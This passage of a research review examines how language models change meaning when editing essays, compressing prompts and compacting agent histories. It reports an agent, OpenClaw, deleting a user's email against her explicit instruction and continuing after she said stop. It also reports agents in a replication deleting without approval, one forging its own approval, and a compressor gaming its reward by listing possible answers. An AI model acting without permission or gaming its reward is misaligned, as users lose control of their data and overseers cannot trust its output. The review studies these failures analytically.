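On the same scale, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. The "minimal" prompt also changed the vocabulary substantially. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use every word at the same rate and rises as those rates differ more. The students' own revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude averaged 0.476 for general revision, but all three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 with the "minimal" prompt.

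The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is therefore the better test of whether a model can leave the content alone. But in the main experiment, the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A request for better evidence conflicts with an instruction to fix only the grammar. With the comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini on the second embedding program's scale, about three times as far as the 0.010 to 0.013 measured without them. So a plain request for grammar corrections changed the essays far less than the study's headline suggests.

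### A grammar edit that reverses the argument

Small average shifts can still include serious mistakes. One student ended an essay by doubting that America was ready for self-driving cars. The passage had no grammatical errors, but Claude changed almost everything in it that mattered:

| Student | Claude's grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | adds a prediction about costs |
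| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | removes the hedge |
| nothing | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | adds a condition and takes the advantages for granted |

The student argued that the disadvantages are at least as great as the advantages, so perhaps the country should wait. In Claude's version, the country isn't ready because the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits, but that would be a reason to go ahead. Claude also expressed more certainty than the student that the country should wait.

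Some of the additions may have come from the expert's comments or from elsewhere in the essay. The reversal is a mistake, and saving space doesn't explain it, because the passage grew from 32 words to 47.

### Style and meaning in one number

An embedding reflects style as well as content. If an editor turned a chatty essay into formal prose without changing any claims, its embedding would still move. The students were free to change their arguments, and an expert had encouraged them to in comments, yet their essays moved less than the models' versions did. Much of the extra distance in the models' revisions is therefore probably due to style.

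Embeddings can also miss a change in meaning. Claude's reversed comparison is still about whether self-driving cars are worth having, so it might barely change the essay's embedding. Laban and colleagues compared embeddings with a detailed check of each document's contents and found that damaged documents still tended to score as very similar to the originals. Among documents within 20% of their original length, the scores from one embedding program had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the detailed check.

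Most of the other evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues consists of word counts, which don't settle whether the meaning changed. With the "minimal" prompt, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. In general revisions, the models also used more positive words (37% to 54%) and more negative ones (24% to 38%). So the models replaced the students' personal style with a more formal and emphatic one. A writer might object to that, but the changes could have left every claim intact.

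A separate experiment did look at what essays concluded. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. A model then classed each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had GPT-4o mini write much of the text than among those who had no access to it. However, the participants weren't asking for edits to a finished draft. They also chose how much to use GPT-4o mini, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

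The best evidence that editing changes meaning is therefore the published examples, such as the grammar edit. In another example, a student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced all four to a clause about the technology being "imperfect" and needing development and regulation. The essay still supports self-driving cars but no longer explains the case against them. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they chose the examples as illustrations and don't report how often this happened.

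### Making an edit and undoing it

Laban and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by using edits with a known correct result. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set has five to ten pairs of instructions. In one pair, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original document.

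Each edit counts as one interaction, so two interactions make a round trip. The model starts each edit in a new session, without seeing the earlier ones, and uses whatever document the previous edit produced. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1 (the published scores multiply it by 100).

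The researchers wrote a separate program to calculate similarity in each field. The one for recipes separates the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. A recipe returned with its steps intact, its ingredients 90% right and only half its tips would score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

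The method can't show which of the two edits caused an error. A model that did only part of the first edit could also find it easier to undo. A model judge classed about one edit in six as only partly carried out, so the scores may be slightly too high. The tasks can't include condensing, because nobody can restore the exact wording of a condensed text. But they do test whether a model can change a document's form without losing its content, which every condensation requires.

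### A few large errors

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over 20 interactions. The table shows some of the results. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure | Share of losses from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
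| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The top three models lost about 25 points on average, which the researchers describe as corrupting 25% of the content. The losses were uneven, so a typical document was not a quarter wrong. Most of Gemini's runs had no critical failure. Across the top three models, the runs that did have one lost roughly 50 points to such failures on average, going by the published figures. Someone who delegated this work would usually get back a document with limited damage, but sometimes one that had lost about half its score.

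An early check may also be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip (91.5 and 91.1), but after ten, GPT-5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1.

The researchers also separated missing content from wrong content by counting elements such as ingredients or ledger entries. If a document keeps 90% of its elements but scores 0.7, they attribute 0.1 of the loss to deletion and the other 0.2 to corruption. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the losses for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This makes the stronger models' errors harder to notice, because a user might see that a ledger has lost ten entries but would probably miss three wrong amounts in one that looks complete.

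### What makes the damage worse

Longer documents degraded more, and the effect of length grew with each edit. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. When the researchers continued to 100 interactions, its score fell to 58.7.

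Unneeded material also lowered scores. In the main test, the models received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that they didn't need. Without these documents, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8.

In a smaller test, varied edits did more damage than repeated ones. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 after making and undoing the same edit ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. Repeating an edit may do little further harm once it has damaged the document, whereas a new kind of edit can introduce new errors. Edits that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were slightly harder than local changes to the wording.

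How well the models preserved a document also depended on its type. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, scoring 98 or more after 20 interactions, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.2 tended to do worse on ordinary prose, which people most often ask models to shorten, than on repetitive or highly structured text.

The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average. A model that can search for a phrase and replace it can avoid accidentally changing the rest of the document, because it doesn't need to write it out again. But these models still often wrote out whole files, and using the tools gave them much more text to process.

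Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with basic tools. It says commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, especially for structured documents that a program can check, but the notes give no scores for such systems.

Models are also improving quickly. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer. Later models would probably lose less than 25 points.

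Better models may still change more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this with programs that each had a bug and a known smallest fix. On its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 produced a working program on the first attempt 82% of the time, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Some models added checks or reorganised calculations that had nothing to do with the bug. This is consistent with the good results for Python in DELEGATE-52, because a program can still work after an unnecessary rewrite. Programmers can check this by running tests, but there is no equivalent test for essays.

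### What developers say they want

AI developers have published rules against this kind of over-editing. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of its examples, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec more specifically states that when a user asks a model to change one aspect of a text, the model should generally leave the other aspects unchanged.

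Claude's grammar edit of the self-driving car essay breaks both rules, though Anthropic released that model before it published this constitution. Plain grammar requests led to small shifts in meaning, which suggests that models often roughly follow the rules. The shifts were larger for prompts to rewrite and prompts that included an expert's suggestions, but in those cases it is less clear what the user would have wanted. "Rewrite this essay" permits changes to the wording but not the argument, and a model has to infer that limit.

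Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training may discourage such restraint. Like Peters on exaggerated summaries, they point to training on people's ratings, which could favour text that most readers find convincing over text that preserves one writer's meaning. They didn't test this, but their experiment on money and happiness offers some indirect support. People who relied heavily on the model said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI. If users rate such essays just as highly, their ratings give developers little reason to correct the problem.

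In DELEGATE-52, the instructions specified exactly what to change, and the models nearly always tried to follow them. Even so, GPT-5.4 had a critical failure on the first round trip in about one run in seven. A rule about interpreting requests can't prevent these failures, because the model understood the request but made a mistake in carrying it out.

*WordInferBench* (2026) includes a more direct test of OpenAI's rule. When an agent edits a Word document, a program compares the parts the agent had no reason to change with the same parts of a reference version. This is harder with a grammar edit, because the corrections may affect every sentence and leave no passage that should stay identical.

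## Text compressed for a model to read

Prompt compression shortens the input to a language model to save computation. People seldom read the result, so they rarely get the chance to object to it, as they could with a grammar edit. Because the compressed text is meant for another model, it can be ungrammatical, or not consist of words at all, as long as that model can still do its task. Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Cmprsr* that using a small model to cut prompts to 30% of their length would reduce the cost of GPT-5's input by 64%, after paying for the small model.

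### Deleting words

The simplest method keeps some of the words and deletes the rest. In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to choose which words to keep. They first had GPT-4 shorten transcripts of council meetings, in pieces of up to 512 tokens because it cut longer pieces too heavily. They told GPT-4 to remove only unimportant words and not to change, reorder or add any. It sometimes broke these rules, so they used a program to match its output to the transcript and label every original word "keep" or "discard", then trained the small model on these labels.

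To shorten a new text of N words to a length ratio of τ, the small model first gives each word a probability of being worth keeping, taking into account the words on both sides. The program then keeps the τN words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. For a 1,000-word text and a ratio of 0.3, it keeps 300 words.

Compressing text for a model to read works well for some purposes. GPT-3.5 answered 86.9% of questions about meetings correctly from transcripts cut to a third of their length, compared with 87.8% from the full transcripts.

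Deletion prevents the compressor from adding words, but it can still change what a text says. Pan and colleagues say that deletion guarantees faithfulness, but one of their own examples is a transcript whose meaning changes when GPT-4 shortens it. In the original, a city manager recommends three resolutions: joining the Victory Pace programme, joining the California First programme, and consenting to the inclusion of "certain properties" in a third programme. GPT-4's version still mentions three resolutions but lists only two, omitting Victory Pace. It also cuts "certain", so the consent now seems to cover properties in general. The small model learned what to delete from examples like this.

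### Rewriting for a model

A compressor that can also change words has more ways to save space. Zakazov and colleagues tested 25 ordinary language models as compressors and found that they often missed the requested length. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 11% of meeting transcripts whether told to keep 30% or 50%. GPT-4.1 mini, the best overall, kept 17% when told to keep 10%, and 33% when told to keep 50%.

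They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do better, and named the result Cmprsr. It first learned from GPT-4.1 mini's compressions, each labelled with its true length. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, came next. The score had two parts:

R = [1 − max(0, r − t)] + 1 / (1 − ℓ)

r is the length ratio of the output and t is the requested ratio, so the first part penalises only outputs that are too long. The second part measures quality. The researchers took a summary of the original text and tested how well another model could predict its words from the compressed text alone. ℓ is the average log probability this model gave the correct words. The quality score is 1 if the model gives every correct word a probability of 1, which makes ℓ 0, and about 0.59 if it gives each a probability of one half.

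An earlier version rewarded the compressor when a model could answer questions from its output. The compressor learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing the text. Using a summary prevented this, but it rewards keeping only the main points, so the compressed text can lose details that the summary omits without lowering the score.

On questions about meetings, Cmprsr did slightly better than LLMLingua-2, with 43% correct against 41% at a target ratio of 0.5. The gap was much larger on short mathematics problems (72% against 54%), which contain few unnecessary words.

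Zakazov and colleagues also published both programs' versions of a company meeting, with a target ratio of 0.3:

| In the meeting | LLMLingua-2 | Cmprsr |
|---|---|---|
| training starts next week, infrastructure work went live yesterday, a customer package is due by the end of the month | "training infrastructure improvements value-add package end month" | all three times kept |
| the cost of acquiring customers fell by 12% | "customer cost decreased 12%" | "Customer acquisition cost decreased 12%" |
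| planned November release to selected customers, as a pilot | "release November" | "plan release select customers November pilot" |
| "We believe" competition explains slow growth in one segment | "increased competition" | "due competition" |
| "some customers" found an update confusing | "UI updates confusing" | "customers found recent UI updates confusing" |

The first row is the clearest case of deletion changing the meaning. Every word in LLMLingua-2's version comes from the meeting, but the infrastructure work that went live yesterday now seems to be due at the end of the month. Cmprsr avoids this error, though it also kept more of the text (36%, compared with 30% for LLMLingua-2). Cmprsr still turned a belief about competition into a cause and "some customers" into "customers". Models make the same changes in certainty and scope when they write for people.

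### Turning words into memory tokens

Other methods replace words with vectors. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, before processing it. Ordinary tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, with one vector per entry. A memory token is a vector that doesn't have to match any entry, so it can hold information about many words. Researchers call this approach soft compression, and call deleting or rewriting words hard compression.

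*When Less is More* (2026), a study by researchers at Baidu and three universities, uses a typical design with two models, a compressor and a decoder. The compressor reads 256 tokens of text followed by blank slots, and the vectors it produces at those slots are the memory tokens. There are 64 memory tokens at 4× compression, 16 at 16× and 4 at 64×. The decoder receives the memory tokens and tries to write out the original text.

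Training adjusts the compressor and leaves the decoder unchanged. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_k and memory tokens Z, the compressor's penalty for poor reconstruction is

−Σ log P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}, Z)

where P is the probability that the decoder gives to each correct token, given the memory and the tokens before it. If the source has "white" and the decoder gives that word a probability of 0.9, the penalty for the word is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. A second penalty of the same form covers the next passage of the document, which the decoder has to predict from the memory of the first.

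Nobody can read memory tokens, so a developer can't check them for a missing date or hedge. A natural test is to have the decoder reconstruct the original text. If it can, the memory tokens, combined with what the decoder learned in training, must have held enough information to restore it.

### Larger compressors and less faithful copies

The researchers trained nine compressors at each of the three compression rates. Five came from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and four from LLaMA 3.2, with 1 to 90 billion. The decoder in the main tests was a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers found two kinds of error that became more common in the largest compressors, although earlier studies had reported that larger compressors give better results.

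In knowledge overwriting, the decoded text replaces a fact in the source with something the model learned in training. A white strawberry becomes red, and a passage about the blue-banded bee becomes one about the honey bee. The researchers tested for this using passages with deliberately altered facts. If a source says that Einstein was born in France, decoding it as "Germany" counts as an error, even though he was born in Germany.

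In semantic drift, the words stay on topic but the relations between them change. "The doctor called the nurse" becomes "The nurse called the doctor". "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny", which swaps the exception with the rule and drops "maybe". In another case, a description of bees shaking pollen loose from flowers becomes one of flowers shaking pollen onto bees.

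These are the results for LLaMA at 16×. The first column of scores is BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words match the original. The other two show the share of questions answered correctly from the decoded text. All three run from 0 to 1.

| LLaMA compressor | Word overlap (BLEU) | Altered facts | Drift questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
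| 11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Word overlap rose from 0.82 for the smallest model to 0.86 for the largest, while accuracy on the drift questions fell from 0.83 to 0.60. A developer who checked only word overlap would choose the 90B compressor, which did worst on both sets of questions.

In both families, compressors with 3 or 4 billion parameters generally did as well as or better than smaller ones, and accuracy dropped sharply only in the largest. At 64×, every compressor answered fewer than half of the drift questions correctly.

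The errors also affected ordinary use. In one test, a model answered questions that required combining facts from several passages. It scored 33.3 out of 100 with the full text and 9.1 with no text. When the text had been compressed at 4× and decoded, the model scored 24.1 if the smallest Qwen model had compressed it and 14.6 if the largest had.

### Seven kinds of drift question

The researchers combined the two sets of questions into a benchmark, CoFiBench. For drift, they had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 20 questions about each passage, 15 with an answer in the text and five without one. Each answer had to appear word for word in the source. The questions cover seven kinds of content, illustrated here with an invented passage:

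> Buzz pollination is common among bumblebees and carpenter bees. They grip a flower and shake its pollen loose, because the flower holds it tightly. Honey bees almost never do this.

| Kind | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | What is the passage about? | "Buzz pollination" |
| List of entities | Which bees commonly do this? | "bumblebees and carpenter bees" |
| Exact predicate | What do they do to the pollen? | "shake its pollen loose" |
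| Relation between clauses | Why do they do it? | "because the flower holds it tightly" |
| Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | What does "it" refer to in "holds it tightly"? | "pollen" |
| Role | What holds the pollen tightly? | "the flower" |
| Modifier | How often do honey bees do this? | "almost never" |

A summary could easily omit the last five answers and still be about buzz pollination. The researchers argue that larger compressors preserve this sort of gist while losing precise relations, but their detailed results only partly support this. On web text at 16×, the 90B LLaMA compressor scored 0.15 to 0.21 lower than the 1B on all seven kinds. The drop for the main topic (0.72 to 0.57) was about as large as the drop for roles (0.76 to 0.58).

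Because the answers come word for word from the source, a harmless paraphrase could also count as drift. "Vibrate the pollen free" would match "shake its pollen loose" poorly, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Some of the fall from 0.83 to 0.60 may therefore come from changes in wording rather than meaning.

The gap between overlap and accuracy should also be interpreted with caution. At 4×, the 90B compressor had a BLEU score of 0.97 but answered only 64% of the drift questions correctly. Copies that close to the original should contain nearly all of the exact answers. The published dataset sizes suggest that the two scores come from different texts. The researchers measured overlap on ordinary web pages, but the questions covered about a thousand passages left after they had removed the easiest ones. Comparing compressors on the same questions is still fair, but the two scores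 don't directly show how much a single text can drift while keeping a high overlap.

### Why size might hurt

The researchers explain the two errors with two measurements of the memory tokens. The first is effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the vectors use. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the strengths of those directions and pᵢ is each one's share of the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

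Effective rank is 4 when four directions are equally strong, but about 1.2 when one has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each. Effective rank rose with compressor size, from 975 for the 1B LLaMA compressor to 1,194 for the 90B. The researchers think a broader memory stores a range of related meanings, so "honey bee" remains a strong alternative to "blue-banded bee".

They tested this by removing the weakest directions from the memory of the 8B Qwen compressor. A light trim raised its accuracy on drift questions about web text from 0.729 to 0.745, and a heavier one lowered it to 0.669. The 4B compressor scored 0.823, so the light trim closed only about a sixth of the gap between the two compressors.

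The second measurement is conditional entropy, the decoder's average uncertainty about the next word when it has the memory and the correct words so far. Suppose the only candidates for the start of a sentence are "doctor" and "nurse". If the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. At 0.5 each, it is 1 bit, and the decoder could easily swap the roles. Larger compressors left the decoder more uncertain than mid-sized ones did, and higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy on drift questions.

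This is hard to reconcile with their finding that larger compressors had lower training penalties, since a lower penalty means the decoder gave the correct words higher probabilities. Both can be true if smaller compressors left the decoder overconfident, or if larger ones improved mainly at predicting the next passage. The researchers describe the two measurements as diagnostic, not as a complete account of the cause.

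The experiments ruled out one simpler explanation for the largest compressors' worse results, that the decoder was too small for them. A 32B Qwen compressor paired with a 32B decoder still did worse on every set of questions than a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder. But models of every size used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. A rate that suits a model with 1 billion parameters could be too high for one with 90 billion.

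### What the result implies for chat models

These compressors only had to let a decoder reproduce a text exactly, and they were given no instructions about what mattered in it. The result doesn't show that larger chat models condense worse when someone asks them to. A chat model writes words and can look back at the source as it does so, whereas the decoder has only the memory tokens. *When Less is More* limits its conclusions to this type of compressor and notes that methods which copy words may behave differently.

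Evidence is mixed on whether larger models do better when they compress text in words. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of findings less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when rewriting them as news. In the benchmark by Zakazov and colleagues, large open-weight models usually did better than small ones, but GPT-4.1 mini's compressed transcripts led to more correct answers than those of the larger GPT-4.1.

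### The topic survives but the date does not

Names and numbers are especially easy to lose in memory tokens. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues examined xRAG, a method that compresses a whole text into a single token, in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025). They asked the model Mistral 7B to write out what the token contained, then counted how many of the original text's named entities survived. On texts that xRAG hadn't seen in training, an average of 28% survived. Places had the highest survival rate, at 39%, compared with 26% for numbers and 22% for dates.

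In one original sentence, a singer married Nikos Karvelas, a composer, in May 1983. The model's version keeps the husband's name but changes the date to May 1985 and calls him "a composer and lyricist". In another passage, the Motel 6 chain began a series of radio advertisements in 1986. In the reconstruction, the chain has used the slogan since 1962. The chain was founded that year, so the model may have filled a gap with a date from its training data.

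The cause is probably the program that produces the token. Its developers trained it to find documents on similar subjects, a task where the topic matters far more than the year. Łajewska and colleagues retrained xRAG on single sentences and then on texts with one token per sentence. With one token per sentence, the share of entities that survived rose from 13% to 50%, but xRAG still changed a population of 1,871 to 1,870.

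They also found stronger evidence that similarity scores can miss such errors. They had Mistral summarise scientific papers from the full text and from xRAG's single token, then compared the summaries with the papers' abstracts using BERTScore, which matches words by their numerical representations and so gives credit for synonyms. With the single token, the score fell by only 4%, from 0.834 to 0.803. But when a model judge checked the claims in the summaries against the papers, the average support score fell from 0.97 to 0.39. The summaries still sounded like the right kind of abstract, but most of their claims were unsupported.

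The study covers only one soft method, one hard method and one model that read their output. The wording of the request also changed the reconstructions considerably, so a detail missing from a reconstruction may still have been stored in the token.

### Deleting words and guessing them back

Reconstruction can also test compression methods that keep real words. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted parts of BBC News articles in various ways and had Google's Gemini restore them. In one reconstruction, a "general election" became "general Kennedy".

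A model can reconstruct a document well by guessing information that the shortened text lacks. One method removed vowels and small words, turning "documentation" into "dcmnttn". At half the original length, only 13.5% of named entities were intact in the shortened text, but 76% were correct after Gemini restored it. Another method deleted whole words according to how common they were. It left 62% of the entities intact, and 72% were correct after restoration. The final scores are similar, but the first method depends far more on the ability of the model restoring the text to guess what is missing.

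Four people also checked 54 reconstructions fact by fact without knowing how much text had been deleted. When half of the text remained, 47% to 58% of the facts survived, depending on the method. When a tenth remained, about 3% survived, although BERTScore was still near 0.84. ROUGE-L, a score based on matching words in order, fell to 0.14 on the same texts. Word-overlap scores drop when most of a text is lost, but they are much less sensitive to a change such as swapping the doctor and the nurse in a sentence, because the words stay the same.

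Zou and colleagues compared methods by how useful the shortened text was for a task, how many facts survived and how closely the original could be reconstructed. No method was best on all three. When about half the text remained, a method that deleted the most predictable words gave closer reconstructions than LLMLingua-2, but LLMLingua-2 preserved 86% of the named entities, compared with 77% for the other method. Researchers have also tried LLMLingua-2 on the histories of AI agents.

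A text can still be very useful for one task after losing nearly all its facts. When articles were cut to a tenth of their length by word frequency, the rare words that remained were enough for a search program given a summary to find the matching article among 200 in 99% of cases. But when Gemini restored the articles from those words, model judges found that only 7% to 12% of the facts survived.

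Zou and colleagues advise against using their method for legal, medical or financial texts, where an error in one name, number or "not" may be unacceptable. They see a similar risk when an agent stores its memories as compressed text, because the original is no longer available for comparison. For that use, they recommend deleting only 10% to 20% of the text, keeping names, quantities and commitments word for word alongside the compressed version, and labelling any restored text as a reconstruction.

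## Agent conversations compacted to fit a context window

Shortening a text can also remove instructions that an AI agent still has to follow. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission. OpenClaw is an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had told it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

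Yue blamed context compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the conversation history with a shorter version as it nears the limit of how much text the model can take in. She said that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

### What is known about the incident

A screenshot that Yue posted shows the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Over three minutes she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She says she then ran to the computer and shut the program down.

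The screenshot is good evidence that the agent issued the commands and kept going after she objected. It is less clear how much it deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened.

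Compaction's role is Yue's own diagnosis, and none of these accounts includes the summary that replaced her conversation, which would confirm or refute it. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. The agent later apologised for breaking her rule, but that is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a plausible apology whatever went wrong.

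### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agents run. The agent's software sends the model the whole history: its standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of every action, such as the contents of a file. The model replies with a request for another action or a final answer. If it requests an action, the software carries it out, adds the result to the history and sends everything again.

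The history therefore grows with every step, while the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, stays the same size. If ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens and L is the size of the window, compaction starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, the trigger is 102,400 tokens. The software then sends the model the history with a request to summarise it, and the summary replaces the history. From then on, the model sees the summary and whatever comes after it.

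OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI both work this way. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries cheaper steps, such as shortening the output of earlier actions. The software often keeps the full history on disk, but summarising it again for every message would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

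The loop may also explain why Yue's later messages had no effect. In the loop's basic form, the software reads a new message from the user only after the model has stopped requesting actions. If OpenClaw worked like this, her messages had no effect because they were waiting in a queue, not because of compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports another possible explanation from readers, that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the single word "stop" and she had written something longer each time.

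### Testing the explanation on another inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, mostly from the collapsed energy company Enron, and asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest what to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation history passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A script then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

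The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The 100 sessions came from 20 separate runs. Each run produced one summary, and the researchers continued from it five times with slightly different wording, such as "Keep going" or "Continue". The count of zero before compaction is therefore zero out of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The comparison between 30 and 13 is stronger, because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in whether the agent saw the rule again.

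Only 5 of the 20 summaries still contained the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) that followed a summary without the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) that followed a summary with it. So the missing rule explains most of the deletions but not all. In one of the 13 sessions where the agent broke the repeated rule, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time.

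The summaries may also have contributed by misstating the task. One described it as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. An agent that reads this summary and then the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" has to decide which to follow.

This experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible but can't confirm it, because her agent may have used a different model and different instructions.

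### Side constraints and how many survive

Wang and colleagues call instructions like Yue's side constraints, meaning a user's standing instructions about how to do a task. Removing a side constraint doesn't change the goal, but it changes which ways of reaching it are acceptable. In "Email Sarah to say I'll be late, but show me every draft before you send it", the goal is to tell Sarah, and the side constraint is to show every draft first.

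For a larger test, the researchers wrote 15 side constraints. Some restricted actions or information, such as sending emails or opening a confidential folder. Others concerned working methods, preferences between equally good answers, or the form of the reply, such as using only bullet points. They added each constraint to the first user message of three kinds of long history, compacted the histories, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still there. A human checked 50 of the judgements and agreed with all of them.

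The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Chats | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes words) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
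| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 0 | 36.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

The study's headline figure, that 17% of the constraints survived, is an average of all 24 cells, and no single method was consistently close to it. GPT-5.4 mini kept about half of the constraints on average, and the other six methods kept about 6%. Two of those six had almost no chance of keeping them, because keeping only the last five turns discards the first message by design, and the researchers limited LLMLingua-2 to 500 tokens of output, far less than it would normally produce.

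The chats were probably harder than real ones. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics into one. The constraint began "For the rest of this session", but a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from 127 conversations ago as expired. The research histories for the open-weight models were each one continuous task, yet those models still lost at least 80% of the constraints.

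The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, together with the histories of agents that had worked on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. They didn't run GPT-5.4 mini on this set, so this result covers only the weaker methods.

### Keeping a rule and obeying it

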